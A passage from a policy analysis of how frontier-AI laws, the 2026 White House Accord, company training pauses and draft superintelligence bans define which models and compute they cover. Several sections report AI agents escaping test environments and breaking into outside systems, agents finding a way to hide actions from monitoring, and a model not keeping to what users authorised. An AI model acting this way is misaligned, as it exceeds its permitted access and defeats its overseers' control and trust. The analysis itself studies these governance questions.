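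California has a slow procedure for changing its definitions. The California Department of Technology must recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, but it can't make them itself. It must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53, so Congress could influence the Californian definition without overriding it. Congress could also displace state AI rules. Steptoe reports that some members have introduced bills to do so, and Levi and colleagues describe the Trump administration as strongly opposed to state AI laws.

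### Ownership records and compute figures

A regulator can check much of the revenue test from ordinary business records. A company's accounts show its revenue, and the regulator can compare them with tax filings and audits. Whether one company controls another is harder to establish, but the evidence is usually in documents such as share registers and agreements on voting or appointing directors.

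New York and Illinois also require large developers to disclose every name they do business under. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50 percent or more, so a 40 percent shareholder who controls the board would not appear. Developers must renew these disclosures when the ownership of a frontier model changes, and otherwise every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Both states publish lists of the developers that have filed.

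With these records, a regulator would quickly spot a change of name and could more easily reconstruct how Larch left its parent. But only large developers have to file. After separating, Larch could decide for itself that it was no longer large and stop filing, and the regulator would have to notice that its name had disappeared from the list.

The compute test depends much more on the developer's own assessment. The seven items in the basic transparency report don't include the amount of compute used in training. The laws prescribe no method for estimating it and no margin of error, whereas the European Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent. If a developer concludes that its run took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it doesn't have to tell the state that the run took place.

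The Illinois audit can find omitted models only at companies that already accept they are covered. The auditor has access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and could discover that a covered company had left a second frontier model out of its framework. A company that says it has never trained a frontier model doesn't have to hire an auditor. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law may have little effect if the regulated company alone decides whether the law covers it, and cite an earlier AI rule in New York as an example.

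Outside parties that operate or monitor a data centre may be able to check how much compute a developer uses. A cloud company's invoices could show that Larch rented enough chips for 2 × 10²⁶ operations, but not how many of those operations went into training one model. None of the three laws requires the cloud company to report this. SB 53 does instruct the Department of Technology to consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered, and to aim for definitions that allow this.

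## The pledges of 2026: the White House Accord and the companies' training pauses

The pledges that AI companies made in the second half of 2026 leave each company to decide which of its models and training runs are covered. Unlike the state laws on frontier developers, they set no thresholds for computing operations or revenue and no rule for counting affiliates. In September, six companies signed a White House accord on "frontier models". In August and September, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training and described what they had stopped in phrases such as "our most capable models".

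### Six signatures

President Donald Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the text fills one page and the signatures another. Trump signed the accord, as did Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

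Other executives came to the White House that day but did not sign. The Hindustan Times names Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. It gives no reasons, and they may be mundane. For example, the White House may have invited only some of the guests to sign.

Coverage by signature is a form of listing by name in which each company adds its own name. It is easy to check whether a company such as Microsoft signed, but the list leaves out companies that chose not to sign or did not yet exist. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asks in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* what would happen if a new laboratory reached the frontier tomorrow and ignored the Accord. There would be no direct consequence. The Accord calls on "every company that is training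 and deploying frontier models" to adopt its controls, but its six signatories cannot bind other companies.

The Accord could still affect non-signers indirectly. The law firm Arnold & Porter suggests in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that customers and government buyers may copy its terms into contracts, and that insurers and courts may start to treat them as the standard of reasonable care. The Cato Institute makes a similar point about courts, but adds that this would take time because someone would first have to win the argument in a lawsuit.

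### What the six companies promised

The Accord sets out four layers of controls and audits. First, each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as the developer intends) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should check them too. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

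How firmly the companies committed to the four layers is open to dispute, because in the Accord's main sentence they only "believe each company should implement" them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* contains a critique by a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, CFIUS's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The negotiator argues that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise worded that way. The Accord uses "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards.

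This critique is mostly right but too harsh. A later sentence in the document, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, describes the controls and audits as critical whether or not the law requires them, and adds that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The companies are therefore promising to carry out the four layers, although the promise is unenforceable. Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

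It is much harder to tell which models the promise covers. Newspapers and law firms have quoted passages that include all four layers, but these passages do not define a frontier model, whether by a number of operations, a capability test or a list.

The wording leaves open which of its models a company should monitor. "Training and deploying frontier models" describes the companies that should act, but the first layer applies to the capabilities and alignment of "its models", without the word "frontier". On a literal reading, a company that trains and deploys one frontier model should monitor all its models, including small ones and those it never releases. This would be close to the organisation-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. A signatory could answer that the whole document is about frontier models and that "its models" means only those. The wider reading fits the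 recent incidents better, since the OpenAI model that gained internet access nine days before the signing was an internal research model.

The "and" in "training and deploying" could matter to non-signers who want to follow the Accord. On an ordinary reading, the Accord describes companies that do both. A cloud company that only hosts other developers' models deploys them but doesn't train them, and a laboratory that keeps its best model in-house trains it but doesn't deploy it in the usual sense, so the Accord would describe neither.

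Nvidia is a special case among the six. Business Standard presents it as the supplier of the chips that others train on, but it also publishes its own models. Nvidia needs an auditor if any of these counts as a frontier model; otherwise, the promise it signed requires almost nothing of it for now.

### xAI, SpaceXAI or SpaceX

Most reports in September said Musk signed for xAI, but Arnold & Porter's list of signatories names SpaceXAI. The White House named SpaceX when it announced a follow-up meeting on 3 December, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

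None of these reports suggests that anyone changed the name to escape the Accord, and SpaceX's participation in the December meeting as a signatory is evidence against it. The difference still matters for the fourth layer, because a board of directors belongs to a particular legal entity. The Accord's quoted text does not specify whether the independent committee should sit on the board of the AI business or the board of the company that controls it. The same question applies to Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, because the outside directors who could form an independent committee sit on Alphabet's board.

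The quoted text has no clause on affiliates or successors either. If a signatory sold its AI laboratory, the buyer could say it had never signed, and the seller could say it no longer trained anything. A court interpreting a contract could draw on the law on successors, but the Accord is not a contract. One more sentence could have extended the promise to any company that controls a signatory, is controlled by one, or takes over its frontier models. The state laws partly do this by including affiliates when they measure revenue.

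### How earlier texts defined the frontier

The Accord's drafters had several definitions to choose from. One was in the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration negotiated in 2023 and sixteen companies had signed. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) limits any commitment that mentions particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company".

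This clause compares a company's new models with that company's own best model. Suppose Firm A's best model scores 100 on an agreed test and Firm B's scores 60. The commitments would then cover a new Firm B model that scores 61 but not a new Firm A model that scores 95, although the Firm A model is far more capable. The clause also does not specify how to measure "overall more powerful".

The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to September 2023, the baseline is fixed, as it was in SALT II, and any later model more powerful than the company's best model at that date remains covered. If the baseline moves with each release, a newly released model becomes the company's most advanced one and no longer exceeds the baseline. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Nobody has settled whether California's law on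 frontier developers is enough to end them or whether that would take a federal law.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google and three other companies founded in 2023, defined frontier models by comparing them with models from the whole industry. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* gives the definition as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Taken literally, this definition covers only models still in development, because a released model is itself an existing model and cannot exceed itself.

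The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, avoid this problem. They cover highly capable general-purpose models and systems that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a model that only equals the most advanced ones counts. However, this definition is in a footnote, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy, warns that it may omit footnotes. Someone relying on such a copy could miss the definition of which models the commitments cover.

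The Trump administration itself chose a different method only months before the Accord. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs officials to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, then decides which models qualify, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The order also led to a voluntary framework for developers of these models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, writes that the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it.

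| Text | Models covered | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | generative models more powerful than the signatory's own current best | the signatory |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | general-purpose models and systems that match or exceed the most advanced | the signatory |
| Executive order, June 2026 | models that reach a classified cyber threshold | the director of the National Security Agency |
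| White House Accord, September 2026 | "frontier models", with no definition in the quoted text | the signatory |

The June order is the only one of these texts that takes the decision away from the developer. A secret benchmark is hard to design around, since a developer doesn't know how close its model is to the threshold. But outsiders cannot check how the agency applied it, and a hacking benchmark would miss a model whose main danger lay in biology, which the Accord also covers. The administration could have asked the six companies to apply the Accord at least to every model the agency had designated. That would have given each company a minimum list of covered models without the need to negotiate a definition.

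### The December deadlines

On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which still called the Accord "nonbinding". According to the White House statement in the CNA report, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. They "committed" to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have the independent board committee meet by the same day to review compliance.

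The dates make the Accord easier to check. In January a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one will have missed a deadline it agreed to. The commitment to hold the board meeting is weaker, because a company that aimed to hold it and failed has still kept its pledge.

The December statement also describes the auditor's job differently. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work as intended, but the statement says the auditor would "monitor model safety". That sounds broader and could mean testing the models themselves, though the White House may just have been summarising.

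The deadlines don't determine which models the auditor will see. Business Standard notes that the Accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, so each company will write the brief for its own auditor. If the brief lists two models, the auditor can report that the controls on both are sound without learning that a third exists. An auditor working under Illinois law would have a better chance of finding the third, because that law gives auditors the right to see the materials they need.

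### What Executive Order 14434 renames

The Accord has "Super Intelligence" in its title because Trump prefers that name for AI. On the day of the signing he issued Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Most of what follows comes from Arnold & Porter's account of the order.

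As far as the law permits, agencies must use the new term in correspondence, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes. The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards laboratory, has already posted a notice that it is changing its language.

The order does not change what existing law covers. Unless another law provides otherwise, "Super Intelligence" has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, which Congress enacted in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. That definition covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, so in federal usage the term currently includes spam filters.

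The order does not require agencies to rewrite earlier regulations, contracts or grants. A company that accepted a grant in 2025 with conditions on "artificial intelligence" still has to meet them. The order also places no duties on private parties and sets no penalties. Arnold & Porter advises companies to consider which term they use in filings, because officials may not acknowledge the old one, but to keep the original wording when citing a statute or contract.

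Trump's claims about the new name go beyond the order. In October he wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". On 28 November he wrote that Paul Atkins, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make the new name mandatory, according to *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. The SEC regulates what listed companies tell investors. The order gives it no power over the terms private companies use, so it would need other legal authority for such a rule.

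One part of the order could change coverage. It gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send him draft legislation with a new definition of "Super Intelligence". The draft had to assess whether this definition should modify, expand or replace the statutory one, and propose matching changes to other laws. Only Congress could adopt the legislation. No draft appears to have been published by 4 December, and the order does not require publication.

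If Congress replaced the old definition with a narrow one, such as one limited to systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, federal laws that rely on section 9401(3) would no longer cover ordinary software for sorting job applications, even though the software itself had not changed. A broader definition would bring more software under those laws.

The new name is also easy to misread, because researchers already use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human. Croxton (2026) points this out in *'Super Intelligence'*, an article for the magazine Defense One. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the Accord uses the term for AI in general. Without that explanation, a reader might think six companies had agreed on safeguards for a technology that does not exist yet, when the Accord is about models they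 already sell.

### Two names for one dialogue

The United States and China have given different names to their talks on AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The American side said both governments had agreed to the new term, but Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term.

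The difference between the two names would matter only if the dialogue produced a commitment. If both governments promised to notify each other of "serious super intelligence incidents", American officials, following the executive order, would include a fault in any AI system. Chinese officials could use the researchers' sense and conclude that they had nothing to report. Washington and Pyongyang had a similar problem in 2012 over "missile", even though both had used the same word. Negotiators could print both names side by side, as SALT II and START I did for missiles, and add a shared definition.

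### August: a purpose and a set of environments

The companies' pauses followed a series of incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments. The best known was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describe these steps.

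"Deployment-focused" defines training by its purpose. It covers training that prepares a model for release, but not the same kind of training done for research. If two runs used the same chips, model and scoring procedure, the pause could still apply to only one of them, depending on what OpenAI planned to do with the result. The phrase also does not cover pre-training or the testing of finished models. OpenAI may have cut back on some of this work too, but its wording did not commit it to do so. The run on hold was more clearly defined because it was a specific run that OpenAI's staff could identify, even if outsiders did not know its size.

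Anthropic described its pause in terms of training environments. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of 31 August, it said it had stopped external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A reinforcement learning environment is a set of tasks, tools and scoring rules in which a model acts and earns rewards, such as a simulated company network it must defend.

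By September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and then entered other organisations' systems, according to Mascellino. The fault lay partly in how people had set up the environments, so it makes sense that the pause applied to risky environments, whichever model would have trained in them. Renaming a model would therefore not have exempted it. The pause never covered training in environments that Anthropic considered safer, and Anthropic does the classifying, so it could have exempted training by reclassifying an environment as lower-risk. There is no sign that it reclassified any to avoid the pause.

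### September: "our most capable models"

OpenAI's pause in September was broader. After a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI stopped the training run. It then said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its "most capable models", according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Tool use means letting a model run programs, search the web or operate other software.

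This wording is ambiguous. If "with tool-use" qualifies only "inference", OpenAI stopped all training of the models concerned. If it qualifies all three activities, OpenAI could have continued pre-training, which involves no tools. OpenAI's later announcement does not resolve this. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had "resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" of its frontier models on 1 October. OpenAI did not mention pre-training, so either it never stopped or OpenAI did not think its return worth reporting. The word "internal" suggests that customers could use the released models throughout.

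OpenAI also described the models differently in the two announcements, as "our most capable models" in September and "our frontier models" in October. It probably meant the same group, but it gave no list either time. A reader cannot tell how many models the group included, or whether it included smaller models distilled from the largest.

NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, while other reports date it to 20 September. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it began on 20 September, and NDTV's date is probably a typo.

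OpenAI also kept some agents running during the pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments to test its new defences. They succeeded in several ways, finding unknown flaws in software that OpenAI uses, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws before it resumed training. If these tool-using agents ran on the most capable models, the pause had an exception for safety tests. If they ran on weaker ones, the tests may have missed routes that a stronger model would find. An exception for safety tests would be sensible, but a drafter would have stated it explicitly.

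| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning, and one large planned run | higher-risk training environments and external cyber evaluations | training, evaluation and tool use of the "most capable models" |
| What the wording left outside | pre-training, research runs, testing | training in lower-risk environments | less capable models, and possibly pre-training |
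| How long | two weeks (the large run until 28 August) | several weeks | 11 days |
| Who decided what counted | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |

### What outsiders could confirm

Outsiders could confirm very little about any of these pauses while they lasted. Customers could see that the companies' products still worked, but they could not tell whether the companies were training models. The public learned on 23 October that OpenAI had resumed training on 1 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its announcements would have thought the pause was still in force.

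METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate the safety of AI systems, reviewed part of OpenAI's internal system in a pilot earlier in the year. According to the Straits Times, they reported several new weaknesses on 22 October, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Their review concerned OpenAI's defences and does not show which training runs stopped in September or when they restarted.

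There are still some reasons to believe the companies. A developer that pauses loses time to its competitors, and many of its employees would know if the pause had not happened. OpenAI also disclosed embarrassing facts and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This makes a wholly invented pause unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about borderline cases, such as whether a particular research run continued, because an employee might honestly believe that the pause did not apply.

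### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update of its leading model, to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised it to do (Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra covers only the public release of one named product. Outsiders can check it more easily than any of the pauses, because anyone can see whether the model is on sale. It is also the narrowest of the company's decisions. The parameters still exist, and the decision does not prevent OpenAI from using them internally or from training the underlying base model further and releasing the result under another name.

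Releasing a later model on the same base would not in itself be evasion. OpenAI withheld the product because of a fault, and further training is the obvious way to repair one. Giving the repaired model a new number would be normal practice and might help customers tell the two apart. Outsiders would need a test of whether the new model stays within its users' instructions, because they could not tell from its name whether it still had the fault. OpenAI would therefore have made a more useful pledge by promising not to release any model until it passed that test. Under the European Commission's lifecycle rule, the old and new versions would probably count as one model, with one set of records.

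### The case for loose wording

"Defined broadly" was quite good wording for an instruction to staff. OpenAI's engineers knew which models were the most capable, and the phrase told them to stop when in doubt. A company that has just found its agent on the open internet should stop before it defines its terms. OpenAI's 11 days in September would hardly have been enough to draft a compute threshold, let alone agree one with anybody else.

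Loose wording may also have made the Accord possible. Six competitors signed the same text on the same day, and any numerical limit in it would have been stricter for some than for others. An undefined term also gives engineers no exact limit to design for, such as the one Nvidia had with the H20. The Cato Institute praises the Accord's flexibility because AI systems change quickly, and a company that can choose its own auditor and adjust its own controls doesn't have to wait for a regulator to catch up.

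But the Cato Institute relies on enforcement to make this flexibility safe. It expects the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to act against companies that break their public promises. Arnold & Porter also mention private lawsuits, and action by the SEC if a listed company misleads its investors. All of these remedies depend on showing that a company's statement was false or misleading. If OpenAI had kept training its third-best model in September, it could have said that this was not one of its most capable models, and a regulator would have had trouble proving otherwise. The Cato Institute acknowledges this difficulty when it asks which agency or document would determine whether controls are "robust".

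The companies could add lists of what they have paused and still keep most of the flexibility. A pause of a few weeks needs no general definition, because no one can plan and train a new frontier model in that time. A company can name the models and runs it has stopped, state any exceptions, and announce the end of the pause on the day it ends. If the names would reveal unreleased products, it can give the list to an outside evaluator and publish only the number of entries.

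The Accord is meant to last, so the companies would have to keep adding new models to a list of models. The standards they have promised for 31 January would be a good place to specify when a new model must be added and whether the list includes models trained by sister companies.

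## Draft bans on advanced AI: thresholds for training runs and chip clusters

The White House Accord doesn't define a frontier model, but people who want to ban advanced AI have had to define much more. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, published a draft international agreement. In September 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill with a similar aim. Neither is law. Both would set numerical limits on training and prohibit superintelligence, which nobody has built.

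### Limits at 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws.

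By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 20 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, and training one with 1 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens takes about 10²² FLOP. With H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed, the larger run takes about 700,000 chip-hours and the smaller about 7,000. At $2 per chip-hour, the runs cost about $1.4 million and $14,000.

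MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had argued for a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website has a second text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which uses the same two thresholds. Its drafters write that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are best guesses.

The draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Before a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a government would have to send the agency all the training code and an estimate of the total computation, and give its staff supervised access to the data. If the agency didn't respond within 30 days, the run would count as approved, but it could extend that period repeatedly.

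### Further training of older models

Many existing models exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with published parameters, took 5 × 10²⁴. They argue that the limit should be conservative because nobody knows what scale of training would become dangerous. The agreement also lets people keep using models trained before the ban.

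This alone would let a developer take a model that is already above the limit and train it further. The draft treaty therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for any post-training run, and it classes all training of an AI created before the treaty as post-training. For DeepSeek-R1, 10²³ FLOP is 2.5 percent of the original training computation. Under the European Commission's one-third test for modified models, another company could use about 13 times as much before it counted as the provider of a new model.

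However, the limit applies to each run, and the draft doesn't specify when two successive runs count as one. Four post-training runs of 8 × 10²² FLOP would each be legal, although they add up to 3.2 × 10²³. The developer would have to report all four, so the agency could see the pattern and withhold approval, but it would not receive reports of runs below 10²² FLOP. A better rule would add up all the training a model had received since the treaty took effect.

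Article II of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, which contains the definitions, counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. A developer therefore can't halve its count by switching to 8-bit numbers, and has to count the extra work if it uses 32-bit numbers.

### Sixteen chips

A ban on large training runs needs a way to stop people from doing them in private. Both MIRI texts therefore require owners to keep large groups of chips in monitored facilities. The draft treaty calls such a group a "covered chip cluster" and defines it as a set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 15,840 in total processing performance, the measure used in the American export controls. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

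At 40 percent of peak speed, the largest cluster that can stay outside monitoring performs

16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

| Total computation | Rule in the draft treaty | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | reporting starts | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | limit for post-training | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | limit for any training run | 5 years |

The chip limit mainly protects the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. An owner of 16 chips could secretly pass the reporting threshold within three weeks and the post-training limit within six months, but would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. H100s are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a developer who could train the model that way would need two and a half years. The book suggests a limit of eight chips, but the drafters think 16 is "likely still safe for some time yet".

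The draft's counting rule makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same task. Three H100 servers with eight chips each form a covered cluster if they are in one building, even if they are not connected. Chips in ten countries count together if they train one model, even over slow connections.

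The rule doesn't mention owners, so a company can't avoid it by giving half its chips to a subsidiary in the same building. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces likewise counted tanks by type and location. The draft's rule could also apply to unrelated customers, because if two of them each have ten chips in one data centre, those chips together seem to form a covered cluster.

Article V also bans evasion. Governments may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to avoid the rule, and owners of small groups of chips may not move them between sites to defeat monitoring. This covers methods that the drafters didn't foresee, but officials would have to show why somebody moved the chips. The wording also leaves a gap at exactly 16 H100-equivalents, the size of two ordinary eight-chip servers. The definition covers clusters above 16, while the permission to keep chips unmonitored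 refers to those with "less than 16".

A limit on computing capacity alone can miss hardware with other strengths, such as Nvidia's H20, which has fast memory. A cluster definition covers more of the relevant hardware if it also limits total memory, because a model's parameters must fit in memory before anyone can train or run the model.

### Does the presumption of aim replace proof of intent?

The draft treaty defines artificial superintelligence as any AI whose superhuman abilities would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article I forbids governments to develop it or "seek to develop" it. Whether a developer is seeking to build it depends on the developer's purpose, and a developer accused of this could claim a different purpose, as North Korea did with its satellite.

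The draft deals with this by adding a presumption. AI development that violates the limits in Article IV without the agency's explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

Suppose inspectors find an unauthorised run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the company says it was building translation software. The presumption removes the need to prove intent for large unauthorised runs, so the agency needs to show only the size of the run and the missing authorisation. Otherwise, it would need internal plans or messages to show that the company was seeking superintelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention also uses quantity as evidence of purpose, but it lets a government explain why it needs a large stock.

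Article IV already prohibits this run whatever its purpose, so the agency could establish a breach without the presumption. The presumption makes the breach more serious by treating a violation of a numerical limit as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the company only wanted translation software. One annotation compares the danger of a country outside the treaty creating superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. The treaty also provides for "Protective Actions" by its members, but requires them to use a dispute process to minimise unnecessary ones.

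The EU AI Act lets a provider contest its presumption of systemic risk, but the draft treaty's definition contains no procedure for this. A two-thirds majority of the agency's Executive Council can authorise exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses that the agency's head considers safe, including runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It is fair to expect a company that knows the rule to ask for an exception before training, but less fair to expect this of one that misjudges how much computation it will use. In such a case, a right to rebut the presumption would be only a small burden on the agency.

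It is also unclear whether the "limits" in Article IV include the duty to report smaller runs. If they do, a university that forgot to report a run of 2 × 10²² FLOP, costing about $28,000, would legally count as having sought superintelligence. The word more naturally refers to the two prohibitions, but an extra sentence could make this clear.

Below the limits, the agency would still have to prove intent. A laboratory might find a method it believes could produce superintelligence with 10²¹ FLOP. Using it for that purpose would violate Article I, but the presumption would not apply, and only documents or witnesses could show what the laboratory was trying to do. The presumption also does not help establish that a run took place or how large it was.

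### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both bills went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that they are unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. British lawmakers have also proposed a ban, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

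The American bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, each with its own definition. The pause covers "advanced" AI systems, which the House bill generally defines as those trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Slow hiring could therefore prolong it, and so could a later Congress by withholding money.

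During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released. Afterwards, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

MIRI's draft treaty sets a limit for new models ten times lower than the bill's, but it is more lenient towards existing ones. It allows post-training of up to 10²³ FLOP on an existing model, though anything above 10²² FLOP needs the agency's approval. The bill, as The Standard describes it, would stop even light fine-tuning of any model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Unlike the laws of California and New York, the bill's pause would therefore cover the bank that fine-tuned Larch's model. It would also cover a hobbyist who adjusted a large published model on a single computer.

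This wording closes the loophole that the hypothetical Firm A used when it called its training "refinement". It would also stop a developer from using training to fix a fault in a model that customers already use. An exception for safety repairs is an obvious option, but a developer could misuse it by describing ordinary improvements as repairs.

### Affiliates, successors and circumvention

The summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, released before introducing the bill contains no clause on affiliates or successors. An affiliate clause is less necessary in this bill than in the state laws, because the prohibition on superintelligence applies to every "person or entity", regardless of revenue, so a small subsidiary would have the same duty as its parent.

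The 10²⁵ threshold applies to the system rather than the company that trained it, so two sister companies could not avoid it by sharing a training run, as they perhaps could in California.

Successor companies are harder to deal with. According to the summary, companies could face "the corporate death penalty", but the staff of a dissolved company could found another, much as former Sugon executives founded Nettrix. Other penalties would make this difficult by keeping the people responsible and the model out of the new company. Some violators could lose the right to work in the AI industry for ten years, The Standard reports. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

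The summary also includes penalties for anyone who tries to "circumvent" the pause. But a developer that stops a run at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP has complied with the limit, as Nvidia complied with US export limits when it designed the H20, and a court would probably hesitate to send its managers to prison. The clause would work better against a company that falsified its records or hid part of a run.

### A definition that may apply too late

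The permanent ban depends on what a system can do. The sponsors' early summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. By 23 September the wording was narrower. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a definition that covers an AI that "exceeds" human abilities "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

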